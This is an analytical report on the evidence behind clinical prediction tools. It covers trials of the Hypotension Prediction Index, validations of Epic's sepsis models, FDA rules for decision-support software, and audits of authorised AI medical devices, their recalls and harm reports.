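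Most later trials agree with the Amsterdam result, but their design favours the index. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, a 2024 trial of 60 patients, anaesthetists in the index group began treatment when the index passed 85, while those in the comparison group waited until the pressure fell below 65 mmHg. The average depth of hypotension over the operation was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it. Doctors who can treat before the pressure falls will record less low pressure than doctors who must wait, whatever prompts the earlier treatment.

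A fair test would give both groups an early alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in early 2026, is the protocol for such a trial. They plan to randomise 142 patients to either an alarm that sounds when the index exceeds 85 or one that sounds when the pressure drops below 72 mmHg. Part of the screen will be covered so that anaesthetists do not know which alarm they are hearing. The trial aims to show that the pressure alarm is not worse than the index alarm. Until the results are published, the evidence that the index adds nothing to a simple alarm comes from accuracy studies.

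### Trials that measured patient outcomes

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports HYT, the largest trial of the index. The investigators randomised older or sicker patients having major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In the index group, anaesthetists gave fluid or drugs when the index exceeded 80. In the control group, they followed local practice and could use any monitor without the index. Edwards had no role in the trial, though several investigators had received fees from the company.

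| | Index (459 patients) | Standard care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any kidney injury within 7 days | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Drugs to raise pressure or support the heart | 89.1% | 76.9% |

None of the differences in patient outcomes was statistically significant. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a halving of serious kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic, and fewer patients than expected had such an injury. The confidence interval runs from a 46% reduction to a 49% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible.

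The bigger weakness is that the researchers did not collect blood-pressure readings during the operations. The greater use of drugs suggests that anaesthetists acted on the alarms, but nobody can tell how much hypotension they prevented. The result could mean that the index did not reduce hypotension in these hospitals, or that it did but the patients were no better off.

A smaller trial points to the second explanation. *Year in Review 2025* describes how Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery to index-guided or standard treatment. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but five of its 75 patients developed kidney injury, compared with three of 71 in the standard-treatment group. These numbers are far too small to show harm or rule out a benefit.

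*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients in the index groups spent about 20 fewer minutes with a pressure below 65. The odds ratio was 0.85 for kidney injury (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13) and 1.10 for complications (0.83 to 1.46). Only four trials reported these two outcomes, and 917 of their 1,310 patients came from HYT, so the pooled results do little to confirm HYT's findings independently.

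Edwards began its own randomised trial, SMART-BP, at 11 sites. Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists the trial as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

### Whether avoiding low pressure helps patients

Even a perfect predictor would not help patients if preventing brief hypotension did not improve their outcomes. The case for prevention comes mainly from observational studies, in which patients with low blood pressure did worse. Frail patients and those who bleed heavily are more likely to have both low pressure and complications, so low pressure may partly reflect frailty or bleeding rather than cause the complications. Drugs that constrict blood vessels can also raise blood pressure without increasing blood flow to the kidneys.

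Two large trials published in October 2025 tested more active control of blood pressure without using the index. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) summarises both. In IMPROVE-multi, investigators at 15 German centres randomised 1,142 patients to a target based on their own night-time pressure or to the usual minimum of 65 mmHg. Kidney injury, heart injury, cardiac arrest or death within a week affected 34% of patients with the personalised target and 31% of those with the usual minimum. In PRETREAT, Dutch investigators set targets of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg according to each patient's predicted risk of hypotension. They stopped the trial for futility after 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients, because disability six months later was almost the same as with usual care.

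ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets in Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 15 trials with 15,603 adults. Higher targets did not reduce kidney injury, heart injury or deaths. Fewer patients became delirious, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. An earlier trial, INPRESS, did find less organ dysfunction when doctors tailored the pressure target to each patient.

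These trials are evidence against raising the pressure well above 65, but they are weaker evidence about falls below it, because anaesthetists in the usual-care groups were also trying to prevent those. The index is meant to prevent such falls, so the trials do not rule out a benefit from it, but they make a large one unlikely, since patients with higher targets should also have spent less time below 65.

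The GUARDIAN trial may give a firmer answer. Clinical Trials Finder's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists it as still recruiting, and says it plans to randomise 6,254 patients to tight or routine blood pressure control and count serious complications over 30 days. If tight control does help, hospitals will still need to know whether using the index achieves it any better than an ordinary pressure alarm.

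## Sepsis alerts and the software that escapes FDA review

Edwards could not sell the Hypotension Prediction Index until the FDA had authorised it. In 2018 Epic Systems, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model without such authorisation. The model warns hospital staff of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly.

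Sepsis is a reaction to infection so extreme that it damages the patient's own organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which work best when given early. But the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in many other illnesses.

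CIDRAP adds that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%. This is close to an estimate from a 2006 observational study of septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in which blood pressure collapses. Speed probably matters less in milder cases. Antibiotics have side effects and breed resistant bacteria, so a false alarm that leads to treatment does some harm.

### How a risk score becomes an alert

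Every 15 minutes, Epic's software calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the latest vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record. The hospital sets the score that triggers an alert, chooses who receives it (a nurse, a doctor, a pharmacist or a team monitoring remotely) and may silence repeat alerts for some hours. Two hospitals with the same model can therefore have very different alerts.

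Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

### The Michigan validation of 2021

Researchers at the same university published their test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

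The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, compared with a 7% rate of sepsis across all stays. The AUC was 0.63.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

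Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

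The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Scoring such a model on how well it predicts when doctors will treat sepsis gives it credit for detecting what doctors have already done. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that hospitals tune the model before using it. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

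A higher threshold would indeed have reduced the false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The AUC covers every threshold, and 0.63 is not much better than chance, so the choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor performance. The 183 patients are the best evidence for the model, though the study could not show whether an alert would have led to their earlier treatment.

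Several later validations also found the original model inaccurate, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), which tested it in two county emergency departments in Houston. Results varied widely between hospitals, with published AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

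Another Michigan team found in 2024 that the model might be picking up doctors' suspicions. Jenna Wiens, one of the team's leaders, said in Becker's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* that some of the data probably reflect a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. For example, a doctor who orders a particular blood test often already suspects sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations had published benefits, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

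### The rebuilt model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of algorithm and the international consensus definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3). Each hospital can also fine-tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

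| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores over the threshold per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

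The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. Its AUCs were close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide.

The study's figures still make the tool look more accurate than a nurse would find it. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to between 42% and 54%, although staff may not have needed an alert for patients that ill on arrival. The reference standard also leaves out cases that nobody noticed or treated, because it counts sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics.

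The AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. The AUC per visit gives the model credit if any of a patient's scores before sepsis was high, and a typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. When every score was counted separately, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. The preprint on patient-level and prediction-level evaluation found a bigger drop, from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure is more relevant to hospitals that add flagged patients to a watch list once, and the per-prediction figure is more relevant to those that interrupt a nurse at every high score.

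### The exemption for decision-support software

Decision-support software must pass four tests to qualify for the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance to manufacturers, lists them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
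2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

IDx-DR, the mammography readers and the polyp detectors all fail the first test for exemption because they analyse images. Software that takes its data from the patient's record has a stronger claim to exemption. The limits of the exemption were unclear for years, and the FDA did not publish its final interpretation until September 2022, four years after Epic released its model.

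The FDA's 2022 guidance defined narrowly which software could escape review. According to MedTech Dive, software was a device if it gave a risk score or the probability of a condition, or if it was meant for urgent decisions. McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022), a law firm's briefing, concluded that more products would count as devices than before. The FDA also dropped its general promise not to enforce the rules for certain low-risk products. Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm, suggested that this could be a reaction to doubts about the accuracy of tools built into health records.

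Critics argued that the FDA had gone beyond the law by adding conditions that Congress had not written, and that it was holding back useful software. They included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The Act does not mention urgency or risk scores, so they had a point about its wording. The FDA derives the condition about urgency from the fourth test, since a professional with no time to check a recommendation will probably follow it.

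### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. The law's four tests are the same, but the agency now reads them more generously:

- Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third test. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. FDA staff confirmed at a town hall in March (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026) that this can cover a single risk score.
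- Urgency now counts only under the fourth test, and no longer under the third as well.
- Vital signs that staff take now and then generally do not amount to a "pattern" under the first test. Continuous readings do.

The guidance illustrates the new limits with a score for a patient's risk of future heart problems. The FDA will not oversee such a score if it draws on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it intends to oversee the score as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

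Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm blog post, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say it is unusual to make changes this large without asking for public comment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental. Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", which leaves manufacturers to judge when a single answer is acceptable.

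The FDA still regulates sepsis alerts. Its list of devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. Another entry covers software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to spot a patient who is getting worse.

A score without an alarm is harder to classify. At the town hall, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said that neither an alert nor use in acute care automatically makes software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may pass the fourth test. A manufacturer could argue that a sepsis score on a list that doctors review twice a day leaves them enough time to check it. The earlier the warning, the stronger this argument, because doctors warned ten hours ahead have plenty of time to think.

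The guidance is not legally binding and names no products. Epic's alerts fit its description of a device, but hospitals have kept using them without FDA authorisation.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore and its first successor

In April 2024, after a 333-day review, the FDA granted a De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. It was the first AI tool for sepsis the agency had authorised. The software combines 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests, into one score and puts patients in one of four groups by their risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours.

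The ImmunoScore's indication for use is much narrower than hospitals' use of Epic's model. Doctors may use the score only when they already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. It can help them decide how worried to be, but it cannot alert them to sepsis that nobody suspects.

The developers trained the software on 2,366 patients from three hospitals in Illinois and Missouri, according to Innolitics. They tested it on stored data from other patients. Three physicians reviewed the charts to decide who had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, a better reference standard than billing codes. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues also found, in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, that patients with higher scores stayed in hospital longer and needed more intensive care, ventilation and drugs to support blood pressure.

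These results show that the score identifies sicker patients. The investigators calculated it from stored data, so it could not have affected anyone's treatment. Bhargava and colleagues write only that the software could improve decisions and outcomes.

Two years later the ImmunoScore served as the predicate for a very different product, Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device, which the FDA cleared by 510(k) on 30 April 2026. The FDA's clearance documents compare the two products. The Sepsis Flagging Device is the commercial form of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed.

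| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | Any adult in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis |
| Timing | One prediction | Continuous, within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | 22 measurements and the blood culture order | 115 items from the record |
| Output | Score and one of four risk groups | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |

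The FDA accepted that both products have the same intended use, helping professionals assess the risk of sepsis. But sepsis is much less common among all patients than among those with suspected sepsis, so a flag from the newer product is less likely to be right even if it is equally accurate. Evidence about the predicate is therefore of little use in judging the newer product, which needs its own accuracy data.

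Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first FDA clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, which means that Epic's model had not been cleared. CIDRAP reported that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. However, the indication for use covers only detection and prediction, and the study behind the 18% figure needs careful reading.

### Whether the TREWS alerts reduced deaths

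Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

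The study compared patients whose TREWS alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so it did not compare hospitals or patients with and without TREWS. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but were grouped by how quickly clinicians responded.

Clinicians probably respond faster when the diagnosis is obvious. A patient with a high fever and an infected wound gets a quick confirmation. A frail patient with heart failure, confusion and no clear infection may not, and is more likely to die whatever clinicians do. In the invented example below, response speed has no effect on survival.

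| Invented figures | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases (10% die) | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Unclear cases (20% die) | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All patients | 1,200 patients, 160 deaths (13.3%) | 800 patients, 140 deaths (17.5%) |

In this example, the death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower with a quick response, a bigger gap than in the real study, even though answering the alert prevented no deaths. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences in the records, which removes part of the problem. But records do not show how puzzling a patient seemed to the doctor or how busy the ward was. Bias can also make a quick response look less effective than it is, if staff rush to the sickest patients first. Taj and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious.

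The study is reasonable evidence that patients whose alerts got a prompt response did better, but weak evidence that TREWS was the reason. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals or wards to use the alerts would avoid this problem, because it would count patients with slow and quick responses together.

### COMPOSER and the randomised trials

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model developed at the University of California San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses. It makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which helps keep alerts down to 1.65 per nurse per month. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, before and after its introduction. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from the earlier period (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%.

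This design is better than the TREWS study's because it counts all patients with sepsis, including those whose alerts staff ignored. But the study had no control hospital, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when nurses responded that they would notify the doctor immediately.

Alerts may also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. A patient counts under Sepsis-3 only after a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to order them for milder cases. If 110 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, and alerts add 100 mild cases of whom two die, the death rate falls from 11% to 10.2% even though the alerts saved no one. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, which should have removed some of this effect.

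Taj and colleagues found two randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts, both in emergency departments.

| Trial | Patients with sepsis | Comparison | Result with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarabichi and colleagues, Ohio | 598 | Standard care | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, instead of 22.5 |
| Kijpaisalratana and colleagues, Thailand | 574 | A simpler, rule-based alert | Antibiotics after 46 minutes instead of 50; 68.4% treated within an hour instead of 60.1% |

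The Ohio trial is the best evidence in favour of Epic's original model, and Epic (2021) publicised it as showing better patient outcomes without more harmful treatment. The gain of 1.6 days is a patient outcome, but the alert went to a pharmacist as well as to the doctor, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of alerting a pharmacist, who prepares the antibiotics. The trial also took place at only one hospital. Neither trial showed a reduction in deaths, and both were too small to detect a realistic one. None of the studies that Taj and colleagues accepted reports the 44% reduction in the odds of death that Epic has cited.

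Automated screening for sepsis may still save lives. SCREEN, a randomised trial of about 60,000 ward patients in Saudi Arabia published in 2024, found that deaths in hospital were about 15% lower after adjustment when an electronic alert was on. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. A hospital choosing an AI model now needs to know whether the model does better than such a rule, and the Thai trial suggests a gain of a few minutes.

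### What a review would have caught

An FDA review of Epic's first sepsis model would probably have exposed its main faults. Reviewers ask how a manufacturer established who had the disease, and Epic would have found it hard to defend billing codes with a start time set by the doctor's own actions. Reviewers would also have seen that the model used antibiotic orders as inputs. Hospitals would at least have had a public summary with the sensitivity and predictive value at a stated threshold. Reviewers can still miss faults, however. Those who assessed the Hypotension Prediction Index accepted near-perfect specificity that probably came from how the comparison cases were selected.

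A hospital could not have learned from an FDA review how the model would perform on its own patients. With the second version, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, and all four sites had fine-tuned the model on their own data. Reviewers can check a method for local tuning, but not every version it produces. They also would not have foreseen the surge in alerts in the spring of 2020. Each hospital has to find such problems itself, and Wong and colleagues note that many switch on sepsis models without testing them locally.

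An FDA review would not have established whether the alerts save lives either, because the FDA has not required makers of sepsis software to show this. It authorised the ImmunoScore on the basis of stored data.

Academic researchers did much of the evaluation that FDA reviewers would have done of Epic's model, three years after its release, and the company replaced it. But a critical paper does not oblige hospitals to change their software. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

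## What the FDA's list of authorised AI devices shows as a whole

The products in the earlier sections are unusual because researchers kept studying them after they went on sale. For most other devices on the FDA's list, nobody has published a study that could show whether the evidence behind the authorisation predicted an effect on patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count the exceptions among the 1,357 devices on the list on 5 December 2025. They used a program to copy trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, looked up the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for publications with the same numbers. They also ran an automated search for papers that mentioned a device or its maker alongside words such as "mortality" or "readmission".

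Researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve of the 34 had results on the registry and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Three had a patient outcome as the main endpoint.

| Specialty | Devices with a registered trial | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 of 126 | 9.5% |
| Radiology | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Anaesthesiology | 0 of 22 | 0% |
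| All others | 13 of 88 | 14.8% |

Radiology's low share probably reflects the use of stored scans, since a company that enrols no patients has no trial to register.

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another surrogate outcome, and three measured a process such as workflow. Industry sponsored 32. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and nine enrolled more than 500. Nine reported results by subgroup, three of them by race or ethnicity. Almost all excluded children, and five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women.

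The article does not name the three devices with patient outcomes. Readers have to look for them in a supplementary spreadsheet of the trials.

### What the census missed

A trial's registration number appears in an FDA summary only if the trial was under way or finished when the manufacturer applied. HYT, the trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index, had kidney injury as its main outcome, which fits the census's definition of a patient outcome. But HYT began years after the FDA authorised the device in 2018, so the summary of that decision could not mention it. The program also seems to have searched only 510(k) summaries, although clinical studies are more common in De Novo requests. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

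The census almost certainly missed some trials. It found 34 registered trials of any kind, whereas an earlier audit of 521 AI devices, a list less than half as long, counted 148 with prospective validation and 22 with a randomised trial (Medical Xpress, 2024). Even so, the audit found no published clinical validation for 226 of its devices (43%). The census also slightly overstates the evidence, because its abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective when four were retrospective.

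The number of entries on the list also overstates the number of devices, because each entry is one authorisation and a new version of a product often gets its own. The company Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six products. Alshahrani (2026) analysed the 1,614 entries on the list in October 2026 in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Those entries correspond to about 1,195 distinct devices, 270 of which are scanners or other imaging machines with AI built in.

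Without the repeats and the imaging machines, 925 devices remain, or 57% of the entries. The same share of the census would be about 780 devices, and the three outcome trials it found would cover 0.4% of them, compared with the published 0.2%. The count of three is probably too low, but even ten times as many trials would cover only about 4% of these devices, so the conclusion that outcome trials are rare holds.

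Abulibdeh and colleagues give two poor examples of the danger. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals adopted without FDA authorisation. The other is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and which they say other countries adopted "after FDA clearance". Watson agreed with doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in a Danish study and in 12% of gastric cancer cases in a Chinese one.

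They cite those two studies but give no source for the clearance. Software that recommends treatments from a patient's records can qualify for the decision-support exemption, so the claim of clearance is doubtful. Neither product is good evidence that FDA review fails, and Epic's is a better argument for extending that review.

They object that the missing publications leave clinicians and patients unable to check for themselves whether a device improves care. They add that the gap does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices through reports from manufacturers.

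### Patient mix and study design in the FDA's summaries

Two other teams read the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device: Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Found in the summaries | Windecker and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
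|---|---|---|
| Devices, and date of the latest | 903, August 2024 | 691, July 2023 |
| Clinical study (Windecker) or study design (Lin) | 505 (56%) | 368 (53%) |
| Randomised trial | 12 | 6 |
| Retrospective data | 193 | 252 |
| Information by sex | 145 | 49 |
| Information by age | 117 | 37 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Lin and colleagues counted a summary under sex or age only if it gave separate performance figures for each group, whereas Windecker and colleagues seem to have accepted any information about the groups. In the larger audit, 218 summaries stated that the company had done no clinical study, and another 180 did not state whether it had. Only 183 gave the device's sensitivity.

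Lin and colleagues also found that 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the study population, and in 13 of those, fewer than 20% of participants came from racial or ethnic minorities. Where the summaries gave the figures, the typical study had 300 participants at four sites. A hospital whose patients are older or more diverse usually cannot tell from the summary whether the published accuracy will hold for them.

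Reporting has improved in some respects. Of the devices authorised since 2021, 19% had results for separate demographic groups, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones.

Lin and colleagues found that three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes. The census found the same number, but this is a coincidence, since Lin and colleagues used a looser definition that included vital signs. Their counts are also inconsistent. They list five summaries with data on efficiency and three with patient outcomes, but count 33 with "clinical" outcomes when comparing the periods before and after 2021.

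The FDA warns on the list's web page that the summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain. Reviewers may therefore have seen subgroup results that are not available to a hospital choosing between two products.

### What a recall reveals

The FDA's term "recall" covers corrections as well as removals, so a company can recall a scanner by sending a software update while hospitals go on using it.

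Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The researchers suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

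This early concentration of recalls arises partly because many of the devices were new. Roughly half had been on the market for less than three years when Lee and colleagues searched the records in November 2024. A device cleared in early 2024 could have had an early recall by then but not a late one.

They also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This may not mean that weak testing leads to faulty products, because their analysis adjusted for company type, year and specialty but not for whether the device included hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that hardware made the biggest difference.

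| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary does not say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies often get a new scanner cleared without a clinical study, and scanners have parts that break. Some of the recalls that Lin and colleagues list were for reasons unrelated to an algorithm, including a cracked probe handle, a faulty lock, a weak battery and lubricating grease that showed up as spots on head scans.

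After adjusting for hardware and other features, Ren and colleagues found that devices whose summaries did not mention a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall risk of those that did, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. They still count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. This is weak evidence that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls.

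A low recall rate is not good evidence of quality either. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a rate of 11.4% for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery cleared between 2008 and 2023. AI devices have a lower rate, but they are newer and most are software. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices approved by PMA, which requires the most evidence, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices. This is probably because PMA devices are more dangerous when they fail.

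A recall requires somebody to notice a fault, so a product that works as described but does not help patients gives its maker no reason to recall it. Radiologists used the early mammography software for years without finding more invasive cancers, although it marked the images just as its makers had described.

### Reports of harm

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices with a 510(k) clearance.

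Two types of product accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, with 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. Their table contradicts this, since the four product types with the most reports account for 82%. Either way, most of the reports concern a small part of the list. Software that alerts stroke teams and similar specialists had two reports, and polyp-detection software had none.

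Polyp detectors have almost certainly missed some polyps. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp the software also missed does not know there is an error to report. If cancer appears three years later, nobody is likely to connect it to the software.

Many of the reports are also hard to interpret. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices overall. The database recorded two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, and neither report attributed the death to the meter. Some of the reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so the number of reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

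The system was also built for faults that show up in one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. Someone can find that fault only by comparing many predictions with the outcomes, so no individual report would describe it.

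Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025. Patients are suing over injuries during operations with one such device, the surgical navigation system TruDi. One lawsuit alleges that its maker rushed the AI to market with an accuracy target of only 80%. Reuters could not verify the allegations. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports only show that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Integra is right that such a report cannot prove more than that, and likewise a lack of reports does not prove that a device is safe.

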